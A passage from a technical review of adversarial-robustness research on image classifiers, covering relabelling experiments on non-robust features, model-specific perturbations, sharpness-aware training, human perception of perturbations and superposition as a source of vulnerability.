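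The restricted ImageNet column is harder to interpret because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes. If each of those classes supplies the same number of test images, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58%, not far below 64.4%. But fixed-target training does not favour that answer. If the numbering follows the paper's list, only the insect pictures, about a tenth of the training set, were labelled "dog". Even if the network classified every other animal correctly, it would have to recognise at least 39% of the dogs to reach 64.4%, although every dog it had seen in training was labelled "cat".

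These percentages show that fragile features can support a fairly good classifier on their own. They don't measure how much a network trained on normal data relies on those features.

### Robust features that leak into the perturbations

With random targets there is another way to get a good score. A perturbation towards "cat" can strengthen the robust features of a cat a little, as well as the fragile ones. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature f that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, in a setting where the attacker can move it by only 0.1. Write y = 1 for the label "cat" and y = −1 for "dog". If the labels are random, the average of y · f is zero before the attack. The attack then moves f by 0.1 towards the assigned label:

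| Picture | Assigned label | f after the attack | y · f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog | −1.1 | 1.1 |

The average is now 0.1, so the feature is slightly useful in training. A learner that gives it even a small positive weight will do very well on ordinary photographs, where f is 1 or −1 and nothing contradicts it. A small leak in training can therefore produce high test accuracy.

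*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this leakage on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a robust linear model and kept its ten features, one for each class. Because the features are linear, he could calculate exactly how far an attacker could move them. He then used only those ten features to train a linear classifier on the relabelled images. When the target labels were random, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary test images.

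Goh describes this as 23.5 points "out of 88%", but the total seems to come from the wrong data set. Ilyas and colleagues report 87.9% for restricted ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10, the set Goh used. Leakage therefore explains a larger share of the result than his comparison suggests. After subtracting the 10% that guessing would score from both figures, it accounts for about a quarter of the accuracy with random targets. Goh calls this a weak lower bound, since features from a deep robust network might leak more. The estimate may also be slightly too high, because he checked the features against perturbations of length 0.25, half the budget used to make the images, and some of them may not withstand the full budget.

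A control in the original paper suggests leakage of a similar size. Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which has few fragile features to alter, and random targets still gave 25.2% accuracy.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern and say it was one of their main reasons for including fixed targets. In the small example above, fixed targets would leave only the two middle rows of the table, and the average of y · f would be −0.9. The attack weakens the misleading signal slightly but can't reverse it. A network that relies on robust features will then give wrong answers on ordinary photographs, so leakage can't raise its score. Goh found the same in his data, where ten robust features scored 6.8% with fixed targets, which is worse than guessing.

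The 43.7% accuracy is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3%, even though it is lower, because the network reached it using fragile features while the robust features in every training image pointed to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues also measured how far the network had learned the misleading rule by scoring its answers against the shifted labels, under which a dog counts as the next class in the list. Its answers matched the true labels 43.7% of the time and the shifted labels 16.2% of the time. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. So a network does learn the visible but wrong rule when the perturbations contain no better signal, which means the test could have contradicted the hypothesis.

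### Learning from a network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations matter at all. He trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the training images), to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it labelled incorrectly, with the images unaltered and the wrong labels attached. A new network trained only on these scored 49.7% on the ordinary test images, more than the fixed-target network of Ilyas and colleagues.

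His explanation is distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how that network classifies. In one experiment, he trained a network to read handwritten digits, used it to label pictures of clothing, and trained a second network on those pictures and labels. A dress might be labelled "8", for example. The second network read 91.0% of real digits correctly, and 94.5% when he adjusted the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits. On this view, the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another network's errors, and good test accuracy shows that the second network has partly copied the first.

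Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network can't be copying weights, because the experiment also works between networks of different designs. They say it must be learning the same features, as they claim. They explain Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on this picture learns to connect green with frogs, which helps it recognize real frogs. They add that labels consistent with a network's behaviour aren't always enough to reproduce the network. Other researchers had failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise, and a new network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's relabelled images, which were made with perturbations that don't transfer.

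I think the reply succeeds on the main point, and there is a simpler reason to distinguish the two experiments. In Wallace's data, the first network assigned each label based on the picture, so the label depends on what the unaltered picture contains. With random targets, the label is drawn at random before the attack begins, so the unaltered picture carries no information about it, and anything the second network learns must come from the perturbation. With fixed targets, the unaltered picture does carry information about the label, but that information leads to wrong answers in the test.

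Wallace's result shows that a network can learn to classify ordinary images from a training set in which every label is wrong, and that this is not by itself evidence of non-robust features. The network could be learning from a feature such as a green background, which is probably quite robust. The evidence for non-robust features comes from the limit on the size of the perturbation and from the fixed targets.

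### Repetitions in 2026

Two studies from 2026 repeated the relabelling experiment, both with small images. On CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-50, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 62.0% accuracy for random targets, which is close to the original result, and 33.4% for fixed targets, which is ten points below the original but still well above guessing.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* applied the random-target version to five sets of medical images, scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, with an L∞ budget of 4/255. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes so that common ones don't dominate. On tissue slides, a network trained only on the relabelled images scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for ordinary training. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it scored 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.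 Leakage could account for part of the tissue result, as it does on CIFAR-10. The X-ray result may be more convincing because there are only two classes, which makes this a fixed-target test if the target always differs from the true class. The study's description of the images as mislabelled suggests that it does.

Both studies used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. According to the medical study, vision transformers, a more recent design that divides an image into patches, remain untested. There seems to be no published replication from 2025 or 2026 on a much larger model, on the kind of vision encoder that multimodal models use, or on text. The original percentages therefore describe small classifiers trained on labelled images, and some evidence suggests that the training method matters.

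### Features that depend on how a network learns

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features stay useful when a network learns without labels. They were suspicious of usefulness for classification alone, because a meaningless pattern that someone plants in the training images of one class can also lead a network to the desired label. They compared supervised training with three methods that use no labels:

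- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image, and different vectors to different images.
- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training adds noise to images and trains the network to remove it.

They used rebuilt images from the first experiment, not relabelled ones. One set came from a robust network and the other from an ordinary network, both with supervised training. After each method had trained on a set, they froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its features. They then divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches from the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios were:

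| Learning method | Images with robust features | Images with non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |

Masked image modelling had the lowest ratio on the robust set, 0.672. The paper gives 0.134 as the lowest ratio on the non-robust set, which conflicts with its own contrastive figure, but both are very low. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive ratios were 0.791 for the robust set and 0.433 for the non-robust set, where the worst method reached only 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, not real features of the images.

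This comparison is somewhat biased against the non-robust features. Each non-robust image looks like its random starting image, which is unrelated to its assigned label. Supervised training can use the labels to find the faint pattern that predicts them, but there is no obvious reason for a method without labels to learn that pattern rather than the truck or frog that fills the picture. A low ratio may therefore only mean that the pattern is hard to detect without labels.

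A second test partly answers this objection. Li and colleagues built non-robust CIFAR-10 images from networks trained with each of the label-free methods, starting from random noise, and measured the accuracy that every method reached on them:

| Source of the non-robust features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
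| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Contrastive training learned a good deal from the fragile features of a contrastive network, while supervised training learned little. The same happened when the images started from other photographs, where contrastive training scored 41.8% and supervised training 22.2%. Models can thus learn faint patterns without labels, even when the picture contains an unrelated object, and different training methods seem to rely on different patterns. The evidence for this difference is weaker for masked-image features, which were almost as useful to contrastive training as to the method they came from.

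Whether such patterns count as real features depends partly on the definition. Ilyas and colleagues require only that a feature predict the label in the data, which a pattern can do even if some learning methods never find it. Li and colleagues require a feature to be useful under every learning method they test. They also found that adversarial images transferred well between three different network designs when all had supervised training, but poorly between models trained with different learning methods, even when the design was the same.

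This matters for multimodal models because many of them take their vision encoder from CLIP, which learns contrastively, by training an image encoder and a text encoder together to predict which caption belongs to which image. According to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), models built on CLIP, including the open model LLaVA, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks. If fragile features depend on the learning method, a perturbation made on an ordinary image classifier may be a poor test of a CLIP encoder, and removing the features that are fragile in a classifier may not protect the encoder.

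But the contrastive learner that Li and colleagues tested compared images only with other images, while CLIP learns from captions, which often name the object in the picture and so work much like labels. CLIP's fragile features could therefore resemble those of a supervised classifier more closely than the tables above suggest. The separation between methods wasn't complete in their experiments either. Perturbations that raised the contrastive training loss lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but perturbations that pushed an image's vector away from its original position lowered it to 33.2%. A relabelling experiment with fixed targets, using perturbations made on a CLIP encoder, would show more directly whether CLIP's weaknesses reflect predictive patterns in photographs.

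## Experiments that sort shared features from faults of one model

A perturbation that exploits a pattern in the data should transfer to other networks that have learned the pattern, while one that exploits a model-specific fault should not. Researchers can therefore use transfer to tell the two apart without first agreeing on what counts as a feature.

Ilyas and colleagues made perturbations on a ResNet-50 and measured how often these perturbations fooled ordinary networks of five designs. They also trained each design on the images relabelled with fixed targets, in which only the perturbation matches the new label. The designs that learned more from these images, judged by their accuracy on ordinary photographs, were also easier to fool with the perturbations. The feature account predicts this, since a design that readily learns the ResNet-50's fragile features from relabelled images should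 also learn them from ordinary images. But five designs are a small sample, and a design could score high on both measures for another reason, such as arranging features internally much as a ResNet-50 does.

### Perturbations that fool only one network

Ordinary PGD follows the gradient of the network under attack, and that gradient can mix real patterns with quirks of the network. Nakkiran gives the example of a dog that an attacker wants the network to label a plane. Planes usually appear against the sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, and other networks would respond to that as well. To keep such patterns out, he trained ten siblings of the network, with the same design and data but different random starting weights. His attack then minimises

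L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the network under attack, x′ the altered image, t the target class, y the true class and fᵢ the siblings. The sum is low when f answers "plane" while the siblings still answer "dog". Everything else works as in PGD.

He tried both attacks on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm, and tested transfer on a new ResNet-18 that had not been used to make the perturbations. He also repeated the fixed-target experiment with each set of altered images.

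| Attack | Success on its own network | Success on a new network | Trained on the images: matches true labels | Trained on the images: matches shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

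Nearly every image therefore has a perturbation within 8/255 that fools one network but almost never another of the same design. A network trained on these images learns to match the visible object to the wrong label, so it usually labels an ordinary photo of a dog "frog", the next class in the list.

The 2.5% figure may understate how much useful information these perturbations contain. The siblings' part of the loss keeps out shared features of the target class, but it also rewards strengthening those of the true class. Training on a dog picture that has been made slightly more dog-like but labeled "frog" teaches a model more strongly to call dogs frogs. Random targets avoid this problem, because the true class then carries no information about the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 11.3% accuracy with random targets, close to the 10% expected from guessing, whereas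 ordinary perturbations gave 62.0%. So Nakkiran's perturbations seem to contain almost nothing that helps to classify real photographs.

Ordinary perturbations contain enough usable signal to sabotage training. Nakkiran points out that the class names in the fixed-target experiment are arbitrary, so moving every label back by one class changes nothing essential. The training labels are then correct, but the network's answers are off by one class. By this argument, an attacker who slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training image, without changing any labels, could make the network answer with the previous class 43.7% of the time, for example by classifying dogs as deer.

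### Faults from memorised labels

Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares shows one way such faults can arise. The network became fragile as it memorised wrong labels. The white images are nearly identical and differ only in pixel noise. To answer "black" for a mislabelled white image and "white" for its neighbours, the network has to use that noise, and its output has to change from one answer to the other over a very short distance. The same steep changes then occur close to test images.

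Pixel noise and wrong labels are both necessary. Without pixel noise, white images with opposite labels would be identical, and no network could fit them all. If the labels were all correct, the network could fit them without making its output so steep. But most labels in CIFAR-10 are correct, so memorised errors may not explain the faults that Nakkiran's attack found there.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful, fragile features cause some of the vulnerability, which is consistent with faults also existing. They also took Nakkiran's perturbations as further evidence for their view of transfer, because the perturbations did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them. They report that Nakkiran's data set falls on the trend line from their five designs.

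The reply soundly defends the claim that such features exist, but it is less convincing about how much of an ordinary perturbation consists of them. Ilyas and colleagues argue that if PGD added only a trace of the target's fragile features, a network trained on the fixed-target images would mostly learn the visible rule, and theirs did not. But in Nakkiran's L∞ test with ordinary PGD, the network followed the visible rule more often, matching the shifted labels 40.4% of the time and the true labels 23.7%. Which signal dominates seems to depend on the norm, the perturbation budget and the network.

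### How far an attack moves the siblings

Nakkiran searched for faults deliberately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* asks how often an ordinary attack uses them, and measures this in five steps:

1. Train a network and four siblings.
2. Attack the network with 100 steps of targeted PGD, and keep only the altered images that change its answer.
3. Average the siblings' class probabilities for the original image, and do the same for the altered one.
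4. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.
5. Divide by the average distance between ordinary images of the true class and ordinary images of the class that the attack produced.

If an attack makes a model mistake a dog for a cat, a result of 1 means that the attack changes the siblings' answers as much as replacing the dog with a real cat would. A result near 0 means that the siblings' answers barely changed, and the paper counts the perturbation as a model-specific fault.

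This method assumes that networks with different starting weights divide images into classes in much the same way because they learn the same predictive features. Earlier work found this for convolutional networks. According to the paper, the assumption may fail for other designs and data sets, especially if accuracy varies a lot between training runs, and perturbations probably lie on a continuum between those that exploit shared features and those that exploit one model's faults. The siblings also share a design and a training procedure, so a weakness caused by the design would affect all of them and be counted as a feature of the data. The distance therefore only separates shared weaknesses from unshared ones.

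To check the distinction, the researchers applied the small random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts they had used in training to images altered at 16/255. Images altered by ordinary PGD kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Images altered by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original class. These results support the distinction, and the faults seem to depend on a precise arrangement of pixel values.

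The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a standard network and one that had sharpness-aware training, which is described below. "Barely moved" means a distance under 0.05.

| Budget | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: successful attacks that barely moved the siblings | Sharpness-aware: robust accuracy | Sharpness-aware: successful attacks that barely moved the siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
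| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

About half of the successful attacks at 1/255 exploited faults of the standard network, but almost none did at 8/255. The exact shares depend on the cut-off. At 3/255, the share is 14.3% with a cut-off of 0.01 and 39.6% with a cut-off of 0.10. The pattern was similar on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the share was 22.3% at 3/255 and 0.6% at 8/255.

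The faults still exist at larger budgets, despite the fall to 0.1%. Any change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, and Nakkiran's attack found faults in nearly every image at that budget. PGD keeps raising the probability of the target class for as long as it runs, and with a larger budget it ends up changing shared features. So these percentages describe the perturbations PGD finds, not how many faults a network has.

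### Why smoother training leaves features fragile

Sharpness-aware training resembles adversarial training, but the opponent changes the network's weights instead of the image:

minimise over w the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over e, with ‖e‖ < ρ, of L(w + e, x, y) ]

Here w is the weights, e is the change to them, and ρ is the limit on the size of that change. Other researchers had noticed that networks trained this way resist small attacks without losing accuracy on clean inputs, and had suggested that these networks learn more robust features.

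*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives evidence against that suggestion. At 1/255, sharpness-aware training reduced the share of attacks that exploited faults from 51.4% to 9.2%. The researchers then used the siblings' gradients to find the smallest change that altered a shared feature enough to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, this change averaged about 3.3/255 per colour value for both the standard and sharpness-aware networks, and about 13/255 for an adversarially trained network.

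The shape of the loss may explain this. When the researchers plotted the loss around altered images, those that exploited a fault lay in a low-loss region so narrow that small random changes to the image were enough to leave it. Images with altered features lay in a low-loss region about as wide as that of an ordinary photograph. A fault probably also depends on the exact weights, since sibling models with different weights don't have it. Training that keeps the loss low while the weights shift should therefore discourage faults. This training has little effect on a feature that many different networks learn, because the feature survives such shifts.

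A single unit that computes w·x illustrates the difference. If an attacker can shift the weights by a total length of ρ, the most it can subtract from the output is ρ‖x‖, regardless of which inputs the unit relies on. If the attacker can instead shift every input by ε, the most it can subtract is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. So only the attack on the inputs pushes training away from using many weak inputs. Deep networks are more complicated, but the measurements are consistent with this explanation.

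### Fragile parts of recognisable patterns

The same measure helps to explain why training on images rebuilt from a robust network gives so little robustness (2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training). *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found that only 6.4% of the successful 8/255 attacks on a network trained on these images had almost no effect on its siblings, so most exploited something the siblings shared rather than faults of that one network. Such faults could have made the network vulnerable even if it had learned only robust features.

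The researchers then rebuilt a second set of images, this time from the new network. If that network had relied on robust features, the rebuilt images should have looked like the class on their labels. They looked more like the unrelated pictures the rebuilding started from, as images rebuilt from an ordinary network do. The researchers judged this by eye, so the evidence is fairly weak, but it agrees with the attack results.

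Their explanation is that robust features contain fragile ones. A picture that shows the shape of a dog also shows bits of fur and the edge of a nose, and a network trained in the ordinary way can use these small parts without learning the whole shape. Adversarial training prevents this because the attacker keeps altering the small parts while the network learns, which a fixed set of pictures can't do.

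Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested for this kind of overlap, which they call entanglement. They trained networks on images relabelled so that mainly fragile features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt from robust networks. If the fragile features were separate from anything a person recognises, the rebuilt images should not have contained them, and the networks would have done no better than guessing.

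On CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23% on images rebuilt from networks with various degrees of robustness, and those trained with fixed targets scored 11% to 14%. On small ImageNet pictures in nine classes, the scores were 24% to 31% with random targets and 22% to 24% with fixed targets, against 11% for guessing if the classes are equally common. The fixed-target scores are again the better evidence, since robust features can only lower them. On CIFAR-10, these scores are so close to guessing that they support the existence of entanglement but provide little evidence of how common it is.

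Springer and colleagues also found that perturbations made on a slightly robust network transferred better than those made on a standard one. The difference was largest for targeted attacks on networks of other designs, which mostly failed when the source was a standard network. In Nakkiran's tests, ordinary targeted attacks often transferred, but only between networks of the same design. Transfer is therefore an imperfect sign of non-robust features, since a perturbation may transfer because it alters something fairly robust, or fail to because two designs use different fragile parts of the same pattern.

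### Whether the same changes sway people

If fragile features are parts of patterns that people recognise, people might respond to them too. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often predict a machine's label, even for pictures that looked like television static. A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied across participants and images. Some participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and possible answers.

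Many of those pictures had obvious alterations, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller ones. In its most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, of an omelette for example, for as long as they liked. One copy was perturbed towards a wrong class, such as "cat", and the other towards a different wrong class, such as "truck". In some blocks of trials the participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck.

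With changes of at most 2/255, people chose the copy that the networks predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the changes. People gave different answers about the same pair of images when asked different questions, so blur or visible distortion can't explain the effect. But people who classified single images made few mistakes even at 16/255, so the sensitivity they share with the networks is very small.

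Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people far more than those from standard networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed people altered photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. The changes had an L2 norm of up to 30, which is about 20/255 per colour value when spread evenly over the image. Changes of this size from a standard network had very little effect. With changes from an adversarially trained network, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time, and targeted changes produced the intended answer about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

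This fits the distinction between robust and non-robust features, since an attacker can fool a robust network mainly by changing features that people also use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that attack images which fool leading robust networks often fool people as well. Some of the remaining errors of robust networks may therefore occur because the attack changed what the picture shows. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) compares models with scans of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports that perturbations follow brain-like directions in models based on robust networks, but not in those based on standard ones.

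Robust networks still don't classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures that it and another classifier labelled differently, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

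The design partly determines this result. Every answer had to match exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average over all four had to be 50%. One classifier could still have matched people far better than the rest, but none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a more informative comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Part of the mismatch with people is thus specific to each classifier, and part is common to all of them. The classifiers also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't seem to share a single non-human way of classifying the pictures.

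### From small classifiers to large models

These sorting experiments would be hard to repeat on a large language or multimodal model because they require several copies trained on the same data from different starting weights. Training those copies takes little compute for a ResNet-18 but a great deal for a large model. Comparing models from different developers is easier, but their designs and training data differ as well as their starting weights, and any of these differences could explain why a perturbation fails to transfer.

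Successful transfer is also harder to interpret when multimodal models use the same trained CLIP encoder, because they could all inherit a fault peculiar to it. A perturbation that exploits the fault might then work on all of them, and this could be mistaken for evidence of a feature in the data. A better test would be to train several encoders from scratch on the same images and captions, then measure how much an attack on one changes the outputs of the others.

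The proportions from CIFAR-10 probably don't carry over to larger models. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, while a common input to a larger model has 150,528, so the budget at which PGD moves from faults to shared features may well differ. The mechanism in the black and white squares may also matter less for a model that sees each training example only once, since Nakkiran's network was still robust after a single pass through its data.

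Two lessons about testing should apply to models of any size. Nakkiran's attack nearly always fooled the network it targeted but almost never transferred to others, so a model that resists transferred attacks may still be easy to fool for someone who has its weights. Sharpness-aware training helped at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but not at 8/255, so a defence tested only at a small budget may have removed faults but left the fragile features in place.

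## Experiments on features that share space inside a network

Transfer and relabelling experiments measure only a network's answers, but other researchers study how a layer stores its features. They usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of the layer's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for a given input. Under this assumption, the layer stores a feature by adding a vector along that feature's direction, and a later layer reads the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that direction.

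A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere, meaning that one changes the reading of another. Interference stays low when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because few overlapping features are then active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains the vulnerability of networks in use.

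### Seven features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two neurons stores the evidence for seven classes, using seven vectors of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle. Neighbouring vectors are about 51 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.62. Raising the evidence for class 1 by 1 therefore also raises the readings of classes 2 and 7 by 0.62. It lowers the readings of classes 3 and 6 by 0.22, and those of classes 4 and 5 by 0.90.

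If an input contains only class 1, at strength 1, the network reads 1 for class 1 and 0.62 for class 2, and answers "class 1". An attacker who wants the answer "class 2" has to close a gap of 0.377. Let the attacker change the evidence for each class by up to 0.1, even to below zero:

| Evidence for | Effect of one unit on the gap | Attacker's change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −0.38 | −0.1 | 0.038 |
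| Class 2 | 0.38 | +0.1 | 0.038 |
| Class 3 | 0.85 | +0.1 | 0.085 |
| Class 4 | 0.68 | +0.1 | 0.068 |
| Class 5 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Class 6 | −0.68 | −0.1 | 0.068 |
| Class 7 | −0.85 | −0.1 | 0.085 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 0.380, just enough to change the answer. The input still has 0.9 units of evidence for class 1 and at most 0.1 for any other class. About 80% of the effect comes from classes other than the true class and the target.

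With seven neurons, each class could have a direction at right angles to the rest. The gap would then be 1, and changing the evidence for classes 3 to 7 would not affect it. The attacker would need a budget of 0.5, which is enough to make the evidence for classes 1 and 2 actually equal.

### A task with a known right answer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this mechanism on artificial data in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. ICML accepted a revised version in 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k groups, one for each class. Most of the numbers are zero and the rest are random values between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A network compresses the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than k, and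 computes a score for each class from the result. Because the sums give the correct class for any input, the researchers could discard attacks that changed it, which is much harder to do with photographs.

Let W be the matrix that compresses the input, and let w_s and w_t be the directions from which the network reads the true class s and the target class t. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the two scores by

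(w_t − w_s)ᵀ W δ

This is the dot product of δ with a fixed vector. For a given L2 length, it is largest when δ points the same way as that vector:

δ ∝ Wᵀ (w_t − w_s)

In the seven-class example, this vector is the column of effects on the gap. Stevinson and colleagues compared it with the perturbations that PGD found. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, while random perturbations scored 0. Attacks that don't compute the gradient directly matched the vector less closely. With 90 classes, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs scored 0.79, and one based on random search scored 0.55.

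The high PGD figures confirm that PGD works as expected, but they don't show that overlap makes a network vulnerable. The network is linear, so the direction the formula predicts is the gradient of the gap, and PGD follows gradients. An independent team repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and obtained a similarity of 1.00 in all three settings by letting PGD continue after the answer changed. The team also found that the match held when every class had its own direction, although the attacks then failed.

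The better evidence comes from varying how many classes share each dimension. The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.2, in the revised paper and in the replication:

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
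| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Robust accuracy falls down every column, but the number of classes also rises, which could reduce robustness for other reasons. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes is a fairer test. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. In the replication, the figures were 18.7% and 70.5%. Extra dimensions therefore help a great deal, even with slightly more classes.

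The replicating team trained its networks for four times as many steps and used a stronger attack, which explains some of the differences. Its results don't support a secondary claim in the paper that a wider layer is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. With two classes per dimension, the wider layer did worse.

### When two networks arrange their features alike

An attack's success depends on how the directions are arranged as well as how many there are. Suppose three classes share two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). If class 3 lies midway between them, changing its evidence has no effect on the gap between classes 1 and 2. If class 3 instead lies 45 degrees below class 1, changing its evidence affects the gap more than changing the evidence for class 1 or class 2. An attack designed for one of these networks would waste part of its perturbation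 budget when used on the other.

Rotating all the class directions together leaves every dot product unchanged, so two networks with the same angles between their class directions have the same best attacks, even if their weights look unrelated. Stevinson and colleagues used this to predict how attacks transfer between networks. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data: one in which classes were active independently, one in which pairs of classes tended to be active together, and one in which the classes formed a ring and neighbours were often active together.

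The researchers then listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each network and calculated the correlation between two networks' lists. A correlation of 1 means the arrangements match.

| Correlations in the data | Similarity, 2025 version | Transfer, 2025 version | Similarity, revised version | Transfer, revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 18% | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between pairs | 0.47 | 32% | 0.47 | 33% |
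| Around a ring | 0.88 | 94% | 0.92 | 98% |

(The 2025 figures are for seven classes in two dimensions, and the revised similarities are for six.)

When the classes are independent, any order around the circle works equally well, so each network ends up with its own order. The correlations in ring-shaped data make some orders produce less harmful interference than others, so separate networks converge on nearly the same one. The replication found the same trend, although its figures for the correlated data differed.

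### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues tested image classifiers by adding a narrow layer just before the output, which forces the classes to share dimensions. In the 2025 version, they added this layer to a vision transformer already trained on CIFAR-10. As they narrowed the layer from ten dimensions to two, attacks transferred more often between networks, and robust accuracy fell, even relative to clean accuracy.

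In the revised version they trained the whole network together with the narrow layer. They also calculated how closely each attack's profile across the uninvolved classes in the narrow layer matched its profile in the input. The attacks in this table had a budget of 2/255:

| Width of the added layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on common corruptions | Match between profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
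| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% | 0.16 |

The match rises steeply as the layer narrows, as expected if attacks exploit overlap between features. It also rises in a ResNet-50, from 0.33 to 0.80, while clean accuracy drops only from 97.2% to 94.5%, so the trend isn't just a result of the network getting worse at its task.

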